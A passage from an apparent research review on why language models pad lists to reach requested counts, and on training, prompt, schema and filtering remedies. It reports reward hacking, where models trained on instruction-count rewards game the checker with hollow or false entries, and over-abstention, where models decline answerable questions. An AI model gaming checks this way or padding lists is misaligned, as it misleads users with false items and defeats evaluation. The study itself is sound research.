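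Usman suggests that training treats following a schema as a strict requirement and admitting a lack of evidence as a mild preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. Usman's experiment did not test this explanation.

### What these rewards do to answers

Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family with rewards for following checkable instructions. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

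In one of their examples, the prompt was a maths problem about flower prices. It also required certain keywords, at least 972 words, and at least five uses of the word "interview". The model wrote the keywords over and over in bold instead of solving the problem.

The problem persists in recent models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a question that it answered well, and three AI judges rated the answer 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The rating fell to 2, but the checking program gave the reply full marks.

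Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model followed more of the checkable instructions but gave worse answers. That training covered other tasks too, so the instruction rewards may not account for the whole decline.

Their own training runs are better evidence. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five set-ups, rewarding them only for following checkable instructions. On average, the models went from following the instructions on 27.0% of prompts to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On prompts whose instructions a model followed only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points on average.

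These results show that such rewards can lead a model to prioritize meeting a stated number over answering the question. They are only indirect evidence about padding, because the answers usually became less substantial rather than longer. Qwen3-1.7B's average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152. None of the tests measured whether the trained models added false items to reach a minimum.

### Whether raters favour longer answers

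Training can also encourage padding without any rule about the number of items. If people prefer a list of seven tips to a list of five, a reward model trained on their choices may score the longer list higher even when the last two tips are weak. Automatic judges can also favor longer responses, and in 2024 researchers published a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval to correct for this bias.

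Raters' instructions can contribute to this. Yoon and colleagues adapted a rating prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. The prompt describes depth as covering the topic thoroughly, with enough detail, but has no criterion for leaving out weak points, so a judge could reasonably give the longer list a higher mark.

However, newer judges don't automatically give longer answers higher ratings. In one of Yoon and colleagues' tests, a different reward led Qwen3-1.7B to write long, repetitive answers. Their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of them fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

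A harder test than obvious repetition would pair a list of five good tips with the same list plus two weak but plausible ones. Comparing how people, AI judges and reward models rate such pairs would measure a preference for padding more directly. The test should also include pairs in which the two extra tips are good, because preferring the longer list would then be sensible.

Results from successive training stages provide some evidence against blaming preference training alone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested Tülu 3 models after each stage. Abstention generally improved during training on good example answers and then on human preferences, though it got worse for questions with missing context. Abstention then declined after training with verifiable rewards, which covered mathematics and checkable instructions. The study did not separate the effects of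 these two kinds of task.

### Reasoning, search and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that additional training for reasoning made models less likely to abstain, even though reasoning before answering gives a model more opportunity to detect that a list is short. They compared two reasoning models with their versions before that training, using questions with problems such as false premises or missing information. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when abstaining was appropriate.

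The models' written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers. This resembles Qwen3.5-9B's tendency to identify a shortage of items and pad the list anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to say when it isn't.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from 2025 or earlier. Other results suggest that the effect of reasoning varies. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) varied how much OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned. It abstained on 46.6% of unanswerable questions at the lowest setting and 45.4% at the highest. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and was still almost always honest in prose about the missing replies.

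In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues gave nine models a search tool. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while average abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

These were single questions, not requests for lists. When a prompt asks for a fixed number of items, searching could reduce invented padding by finding real items, or it could supply related text that the model copies to reach the count.

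### Testing the causes before and after training

Researchers could test whether count-based rewards cause padding by running Barali and Paudel's prompts on the OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. If the later models pad more than the earlier ones when the schema shows a minimum, but not when it shows no number, that would support obedience as the explanation. A better test would be to train two copies of one model on the same prompts, rewarding only one for meeting counts.

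### Why better-balanced rewards can still favour padding

To make models follow checkable instructions without giving worse answers, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score to the training. If an answer followed at least one checkable instruction, they added 1 to its reward for a good score or subtracted 0.5 for a poor one. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, while the IFBench score fell to 30, still above the 25.5 before training.

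Yoon and colleagues proposed a method called CALIF, which works as follows:

1. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the added instructions and once without them.
2. Software calculates how probable each answer is, on average per token, as a response to the request alone. The two results usually provide a lower and an upper bound.
3. During training, an answer between the bounds earns a bonus of 0.1 if it follows at least one checkable instruction. An answer below the lower bound earns no bonus, and one above the upper bound earns nothing at all.

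The upper bound discourages highly predictable text, such as repeated phrases. Across the five set-ups, CALIF raised the share of prompts where the model followed instructions correctly from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59. It lost some of the gain in instruction following but avoided the large loss in quality.

Both methods could still favour padding when a count is impossible to meet truthfully. Alan's email contains only one request. Suppose the only checkable instruction is to list at least three. The table shows the reward for an honest list and for one that adds two sentences that aren't requests.

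| Reward | One true request | One true request and two padded entries |
|---|---|---|
| Count check alone | 0 | 1 |
| Count check and reward model | 0 | 0.5 or 2 |
| CALIF | 0 | 0, 1 or 1.1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The honest list fails the count check, so it can't earn either method's bonus. The padded list earns 0.5 even if the reward model scores it poorly. Under CALIF, it earns nothing only if its text is too predictable. Neither group designed its reward for impossible counts, but the calculation shows that improving average answer quality may not remove the incentive to pad. The count check would need an exception for honest short lists.

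### Rewards that score precision and recall

F1 does favour the honest list, because each false entry lowers the reward. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports the effect of this kind of reward on a model trained to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. When the reward measured only recall, the model made an average of 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats, although the answer key required 3.15. Rewards that also measured precision reduced the average to between 3.06 and 3.16.

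The incentive for list entries is similar to the one for tool calls. If true items earn a reward and false ones aren't penalized, adding items never lowers the score. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a related problem, in which a model learned to write very long answers to increase its chance of including the right one. The researchers switched to a word-level F1 score.

*A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used F1 as the reward when training models to search for answers to questions that may have more than one. The prompt did not set a number of answers. The researchers first found additional valid answers for 19.0% of their 49,938 training questions, so that the reward would not penalise a model for listing them. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 48.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 46.2% for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model.

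Their reward for a list with at least one right answer was:

reward = 1 − *α* × (1 − F1)

The setting *α*, which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how much a false entry lowers the score. A list with the only right answer and two wrong ones has an F1 of 0.5. It scores 0.5 if *α* is 1 but 0.9 if *α* is 0.2, so a small *α* gives a model little reason to avoid padding.

*KnowCoder-A1* (2025) gave precision more weight than recall early in training, penalising surplus answers more heavily to stop the model from returning a large set of candidates. If a question has two right answers, a list with both of them and two wrong ones earns about 0.55, compared with 0.67 under ordinary F1. Later in training, the reward switched to ordinary F1.

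Like F1@*K*, ordinary F1 can reward guessing. If a model has found one of two true items, adding a guess raises its expected F1 when the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Because F1 is undefined when *n* = 0, the reward also needs a separate rule that favours an empty list or a statement that there is nothing to report.

Developers sometimes want several guesses. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a fixed number of different answers, rewarding each right answer without penalizing wrong ones. Some of their questions left out part of the evidence needed to find the one right answer. On those questions, the trained model's list included the right answer about 27% of the time, while its first entry was right 19% of the time. Since there was only one right answer, any entries after it were wrong.

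A variant also trained the model to give its confidence in each entry and penalised the squared difference between that confidence and whether the entry was correct. A wrong entry adds a penalty of 0.25 at 50% confidence, but none at 0%. This training might not shorten a padded list, but it could help a reader see which entries are guesses.

None of these studies appears to have tested whether the trained models resist a requested count that is higher than the true one.

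### Training models to return a short list

The most direct remedy would be to include impossible counts in the training data. Developers could do this with annotated documents:

1. Write several prompts for each document, some with no number, some with a minimum the document can meet, and some with a minimum it can't.
2. Pair every prompt with a list of all the true items. When the minimum is too high, add a note that the document contains no more.
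3. Train on these examples, or use them in reinforcement learning with a reward that combines F1 and credit for a correct note.
4. Test the model on new kinds of documents and on numbers that did not appear in training.

The training data should include prompts with achievable minimums, because a model trained only on shortages might learn to stop early or to claim a shortage every time. It should also include documents with nothing to list.

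When a model has to list items from memory, training it on a target list that contains facts it can't reliably recall might encourage guessing. The target could instead include only true items that the model gives in several separate attempts. Naser's citation results support this idea, since references that a model repeated were much more likely to be real.

No one appears to have published a test of how this training affects padding. The closest evidence is Ivgi and colleagues' finding that prompts with examples of short lists led some models to end their own lists early.

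Training models to abstain has been tested more, mostly on single questions. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for answering answerable questions correctly, and for declining unanswerable ones and correctly identifying what information was missing. The model got better at both declining and identifying the missing information, and still performed well on answerable questions. A similar reward for lists could give credit for "this email contains only one request", but not for a vague warning that the list may be incomplete.

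*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports less favourable results. It used 1,000 questions to test three models trained to abstain. All three abstained correctly more often than before that training, but also attempted fewer answerable questions. Abstain-R1 declined 87.7% of the questions it should have declined and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined the same share but attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions.

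The training often made models decline questions they could have answered. Trust-Align 7B declined 401 answerable questions, and the original model it was trained from answered 52.4% of those correctly. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy was 57.4%, slightly below the original model's 60.5%. For lists, the equivalent failure would be leaving out true items to avoid padding, so tests of these remedies need to measure both recall on documents that contain enough items and padding on documents that don't.

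## Prompt, schema and checking fixes

People who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt, the schema or how they process the model's output. Barali and Paudel tested several such changes in their extraction experiment, and other researchers have tested filters that remove bad entries from a finished list.

### Changing how the prompt states the number

The table shows the average results for the eight main models when the prompt asked for three or five items. Over-count covers documents with fewer items than requested, the next column covers documents with at least one true item, and F1 covers all documents.

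| Prompt or schema | Over-count | True items left out | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% | 0.53 |
| "Up to *k*" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% | 0.60 |
| "Exactly *k*" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% | 0.58 |
| Shown maximum | 35.7% | 20.9% | 0.56 |
| Shown minimum | 55.4% | 18.2% | 0.49 |
| Shown minimum, with a line saying fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% | 0.56 |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% | 0.50 |
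| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% | 0.59 |

Telling the model that fewer items are fine was the only fix that brought over-count below the rate seen in prompts with no number. If padding is the main concern, the simplest remedy is therefore to leave the number out.

If the prompt has to include a number, its wording affects the over-count. "Extract exactly *k* requests" led to an over-count of 59.7%, compared with 53.7% for "Extract *k* requests" and 44.2% for "Return the top *k* requests". The "up to" wordings ranged from 40.0% to 45.9%. The lowest was "Do not include more than *k* requests", which still raised over-count by more than five points even though it only forbids extra entries.

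"Up to *k*" looks better on F1, where it had the highest score in the table. Precision rose from 0.39 to 0.48 and recall fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, because the phrase shortened many very long lists. A model that already lists accurately has less to gain. With "up to *k*", Gemma 4 31B's over-count rose slightly, from 14.4% to 16.5%, and the share of true items it left out rose from 8.6% to 12.0%.

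A limit also makes models omit true items when a document contains more than *k*. In those documents, models told to list "up to *k*" left out 28.6% of the items that appeared first and about half of those that appeared third or fourth. Some omissions were unavoidable because the prompt allowed only *k* entries, but the models tended to keep the earliest items. A reader who expects "up to three" to return the three most important requests may get the first three instead.

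### Saying that fewer items are fine

Barali and Paudel added a line, adapted from a real extraction prompt, to the schema that showed a minimum: "If the document contains fewer than *k*, list all available ones." The line removed the minimum's effect on average, and the over-count rate was 3.5 percentage points lower than when no number was given.

However, models missed 24.3% of the true items with this line, compared with 17.0% when the prompt gave no number. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often wrote unreadable answers, raises both figures. For the other seven models, the average share missed nearly doubled, from 9.9% to 18.4%. It isn't clear why, since the line instructs models to list everything available.

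The averages also hide large differences between models:

- **Gemma 4 31B** did almost as well as with no number. Its over-count was 16.0%, and it left out 7.9% of the true items.
- **Olmo 3.1 32B** cut its over-count from 42.2% with no number to 18.7%, but the share of true items it left out rose from 11.5% to 34.6%.
- **Qwen3.5-27B** still padded. Its over-count was 42.2%, compared with 23.1% when the prompt gave no number.

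On the hosted services, the line cut over-count from 65.8% to 38.5%, close to the 34.8% when the prompt gave no number. Four of the six additional hosted models still wrote lists 0.30 to 0.53 entries longer than they did with no number. A developer who has to keep a minimum should therefore test the line on the model they use and count missed items as well as extra ones.

### Allowing "N/A" in a list that can't be short

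When software enforces a minimum number of items, the model can't stop early, so the list must allow an entry that marks a missing item. Barali and Paudel added the sentence "If the information is not available, use N/A" and allowed that value in the schema. The share of padded lists fell from 90.1% to 51.0%, still well above the 34.5% when no number of items was specified.

The two smallest models barely used the escape option and padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists. The other six padded about 39% on average. By contrast, most of the open models in Usman's experiment did not use their escape option.

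A model can also use "N/A" too readily. Ministral 3 14B padded only 24.3% of its lists, the lowest share of any model, but it left out 29.4% of the true items. Without the "N/A" option, it left out 9.9% under the same enforced minimum. It probably wrote "N/A" in some places where it would otherwise have listed a real item.

The program that receives the list has to delete these placeholders. They made up about a third of entries in this test, and a database that stored them as text would contain requests called "N/A".

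### Asking again when the list is too short

Some software libraries check each answer against the schema and send any that fail back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once for each readable list that was shorter than the shown minimum. The table shows over-count among the retried lists from documents with too few items.

| Model | Before the retry | After the retry |
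|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |

Most of these lists had no surplus entries until the software rejected them. The error message repeated the minimum, and the models unsurprisingly added entries to reach it. Gemma's result was better partly because 30% of its retried answers included a note that the list was short.

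A retry could help if the model had overlooked true items, but of the 2,452 lists the researchers retried in five runs, only 54 came from documents with enough true items to meet the minimum. The researchers had deliberately chosen many documents with few items, so that share would be higher in some other collections. They did not test a retry message that also said a shorter list was acceptable.

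Developers can keep the automatic retry for answers that the software can't read and turn it off for lists that are merely short.

### Capping a list when the likely maximum is known

Qian tested a limit of three vulnerabilities per security report on models that had been listing far too much. No report's answer list had more than two vulnerabilities, so the limit left room for every correct one. With the limit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's precision on vulnerabilities rose from 0.060 to 0.381.

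Most of the remaining entries were wrong. Macro-F1 barely rose, from 0.219 to 0.226. It averages separate scores, so a few reports with very long lists affect it less than they affect precision calculated over all entries. Qian interprets these results to mean that the cap reduced the number of entries without helping the model choose the right ones.

For the groups behind the attacks, a clearer description of what to list worked better than a cap. Asking only for the main groups raised macro-F1 from 0.679 to 0.789 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.637 to 0.803 for GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with 0.724 and 0.746 for the cap. But the same change did little for vulnerabilities and lowered DeepSeek's score on attack methods from 0.393 to 0.328.

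### Ranking entries by agreement

Another option is to keep the long list and put the most trustworthy entries first. Qian ran each extraction five more times with some randomness and ranked entries by how many of the five runs repeated them. For both models and all three kinds of item, precision was at least 0.10 higher in the top 30% of entries than in the full list, meeting the threshold Qian had set in advance.

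This makes agreement useful for deciding what a person should check first, but the top entries can still be wrong. Among the groups that DeepSeek-V4-Flash listed, precision was 0.32 overall and 0.50 in the top 30%. For vulnerabilities, precision was below 0.2 even in the top 30%. In one ranking of groups, 11 of the first 13 entries were errors.

All five runs use the same document and model, so they can repeat the same mistake. If a schema requires three requests from Alan's email, every run could easily list "Thanks, Alan" as one of them.

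Qian tested this weakness by adding one sentence to each of 45 reports. In one version, the sentence mentioned a fake vulnerability and stated that it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked it to the incident in 26.7% of the reports and GLM-5.3-Flash in 4.5%. When this happened, the fake vulnerability appeared in about 77% of the repeated runs on average.

Other inserted sentences falsely stated that a vulnerability or organisation was involved, and the models usually accepted them. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a model asked to extract a report's claims is correct to include the false ones. But it does show that agreement can't establish whether the report is true.

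Agreement between runs may be more useful for items recalled from memory, such as the references in Naser's study, where wrong answers are often guesses that change each time.

### Generating candidates and then filtering them

A single request for ten good items gives the model two goals that can conflict, to reach ten and to include only good ones. *Generate-then-filter* separates them:

1. Ask for plenty of candidates, making clear that the list is a first draft.
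2. Write down the standard an item has to meet, such as "asks the recipient to do or provide something".
3. Have a person or a model judge each candidate separately, without a target for how many should pass.
4. Return only the candidates that pass, even if there are none.

A number in the first step does less harm because the third step can remove the padding, but some false candidates will still pass. If the filter wrongly accepts one in ten, asking for 20 requests from Alan's email would produce 19 false candidates and leave about two of them in the final list. Asking for five would produce four and leave fewer than one on average. The draft should therefore be longer than the expected answer, but not many times longer.

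Several recent studies tested such filters on lists. In *Noise or Nuance*, Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2025) asked Qwen3 8B to answer 100 questions from memory, such as which countries border a given country. The model then scored each answer three times from 0 to 100, and the filter kept those that averaged at least 50. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that extracts symptoms from clinical notes and then checks them.

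In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer 100 questions whose answers are lists, such as comedy films about martial arts from China. The model received either a whole collection of Wikipedia extracts or the 40 most relevant documents from it. It then judged each candidate answer separately, using only the documents it had cited for that answer.

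| Test | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Clay and colleagues, answers from memory | 0.101 → 0.438 | 0.310 → 0.305 |
| *VERGE*, symptoms in clinical notes | 0.764 → 0.849 | 0.705 → 0.702 |
| Scales and colleagues, whole collection | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.74 → 0.71 |
| Scales and colleagues, 40 documents | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.79 → 0.82 |

Recall fell by at most 0.03 in these tests. It rose in the last one, which was possible because the second step also reconsidered candidates the first had rejected. But with only 100 questions, changes of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

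The large gain in the first row is partly due to a poor starting list. Clay and colleagues used a language model to tidy up some of the raw answers, which seems to have added many bad entries. Simple pattern-matching software reached a precision of 0.268 with no filter. They also tried a filter that kept only answers the model had given at least twice, but its precision was 0.147, far below that of the filter that judged each answer.

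Scales and colleagues got most of their improvement before adding the separate filter. They changed the first prompt so that the model had to give evidence for and against each candidate, explain its reasoning and reach a verdict. With 40 documents, that change alone raised precision from 0.79 to 0.92 and recall from 0.72 to 0.79. A better first prompt may therefore provide much of the benefit with fewer model calls, since a separate filter needs at least one more for each candidate.

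*From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for biomedical questions with several answers. It uses separate model calls to collect evidence, draft a list, check it and select the items to keep. GPT-5.2's F1 rose from 0.41 with a plain prompt to 0.56 with this system. But a single prompt with two worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reached 0.54, so the checking step may have added little.

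*CTI2TTP* (2026) describes a system that proposes many possible attack methods for each security report and then verifies them. Removing the verification step lowered precision by 26.6 percentage points. None of these studies varied a minimum count, so they provide only indirect evidence that a filter would remove padding caused by a required minimum.

### When filtering removes good items

Some filters discard far more good items than those in the table do. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 had to pick the meaningful rules from a long list of rules that software had learned from network data. At least 98.1% of the rules it kept were meaningful, but it kept fewer than 76.1% of the meaningful ones.

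Filtering may remove even more good items when the standard is usefulness rather than fact. *LAURA* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to decide whether existing code review comments were valuable for improving the code. In a hand-checked sample of 240 comments, the filter kept only 60.6% of the good ones. The researchers accepted this because, in the large collection they were assembling, a bad comment did more harm than a missing good one. That trade-off may not suit someone filtering a list of ten reasons for learning the piano, who could lose two of the best five.

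How strict to be depends on what the list is for. Roh and colleagues entered several versions of their system in a four-round competition. The strictest version had the highest precision in every round, but less strict versions had the best F1 in three rounds because they kept more correct answers.

Adding more judges doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for defects in security software, compilers and technical standards. AI agents proposed about 171 defects. Other agents tried to disprove them and rejected about 79%.

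Reviewers were sometimes unanimous and wrong. All ten agents reviewing a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL confirmed it, but a single test of the software showed that it did not exist. In another case, the reviewers unanimously rejected a flaw that turned out to be real. Agarwal developed the method during the search and did not test its parts separately, so these cases can't show how often such mistakes happen. They do support running a direct test whenever possible, such as executing the code or opening the cited article.

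### Rewriting an everyday prompt

Suppose someone asks a model, "Give me five problems with this cover letter." A good letter may have only one problem worth fixing. A safer request would be:

> List any problems in this cover letter that could make an employer less likely to interview me. For each one, quote the words that cause it and explain the likely effect. Leave out matters of taste. If there is only one problem, or none, say so.

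- **The number is gone.** The model no longer has four places to fill after it finds the one real problem.
- **"Any problems" allows for none.** The original request implied that there were five.
- **The prompt gives a standard.** A problem has to affect the chance of an interview. This describes the item, whereas the request for "facts you are sure of" that failed in Ivgi and colleagues' test asked the model to judge its own certainty.
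- **Each problem needs a quotation and an explanation.** These make a weak point easier to spot, and asking for evidence improved the lists in Scales and colleagues' test. The prompt doesn't ask for a rewrite of each passage, because asking for fixes made some models find more fault with correct code.
- **The last sentence makes a short answer acceptable.** A similar line reduced padding in extraction but also led models to miss true items. If the letter matters, the user can follow up with "Is there anything else that meets the same standard?"

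These studies tested the separate ideas on other tasks, so the full prompt is a reasonable starting point and not a proven remedy.

### Rewriting a schema

The schema for Alan's email required at least three requests. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "requests": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 3
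    }
  },
  "required": ["requests"]
}
```

A revised version could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "requests": {
      "type": "array",
      "description": "Things the sender asks the recipient to do or provide, copied from the email. Leave out background, thanks and sign-offs. Return an empty list if there are no requests.",
      "items": {"type": "string"}
    }
  },
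  "required": ["requests"]
}
```

The main change is deleting minItems, which Barali and Paudel recommend for any list whose length depends on the document. Deleting the limit is also safer than relying on a service to ignore it, because some tools, including Anthropic's, move unsupported limits into the field's description.

The new description defines a request and explicitly excludes the kinds of text that padded Alan's list. Models don't always follow such exclusions, as Olmo 3.1 32B's list of skills showed.

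The description also specifies what the model should return when there is nothing to list, in line with OpenAI's guide to structured output. The "requests" field is still required, which is harmless because an empty list is valid. A required field that holds a single value would need to allow null instead.

The receiving program should also accept an empty list as a valid result instead of sending it back for another attempt. If an older program crashes on an empty list, a developer could enforce a minimum of one item, allow "N/A" as an item, and delete that entry before storing the results. On documents with nothing to list, allowing "N/A" prevented most of the false entries that the enforced minimum caused.

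### Matching the remedy to the purpose

**Complete coverage.** A lawyer looking for every deadline in a contract would rather delete a few wrong entries than miss a real deadline. In Barali and Paudel's experiment, models left out the fewest true items when a minimum number of items was enforced, but the minimum didn't help every model find more true items, and it added many wrong entries.

A second search is a more targeted way to find missing items. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that shows the model what it has already found and asks only for what it missed, without saying how many items to find. If the second search fails, the system keeps the first list.

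Combining lists from different models can also find more items, but each list adds its own errors. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence of LLMs for Robust Biomedical QA* (2025), combinations of more than seven models had clearly lower F1 scores than smaller ones. Whichever method the lawyer uses, a cap is a poor choice because it can cut off real deadlines near the end of the contract.

**High precision.** A hospital adding medications to patient records needs to avoid false entries, so it should set no minimum number of items, define what counts as a medication the patient took, require a supporting quotation for each one, and check each entry separately. A source check can catch an invented drug, but it will pass one the document mentions only as an allergy. A cap makes sense only where the developer knows the largest plausible number, as with the vulnerabilities in Qian's reports. People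 should still review entries that could cause serious harm, even if they appeared in every repeated run.

**A pool of ideas.** Someone naming a new café can reasonably ask for fifty names, because weak ones take only a few seconds to read. The prompt should say that the list is a pool to choose from. The user or a program can then remove repeats and unsuitable names, such as those that are hard to spell or already used by a nearby business. Losing four in ten good names to a strict filter may not matter if a dozen remain, but the filter could also remove the best one, so it is worth skimming the rejected names before choosing.
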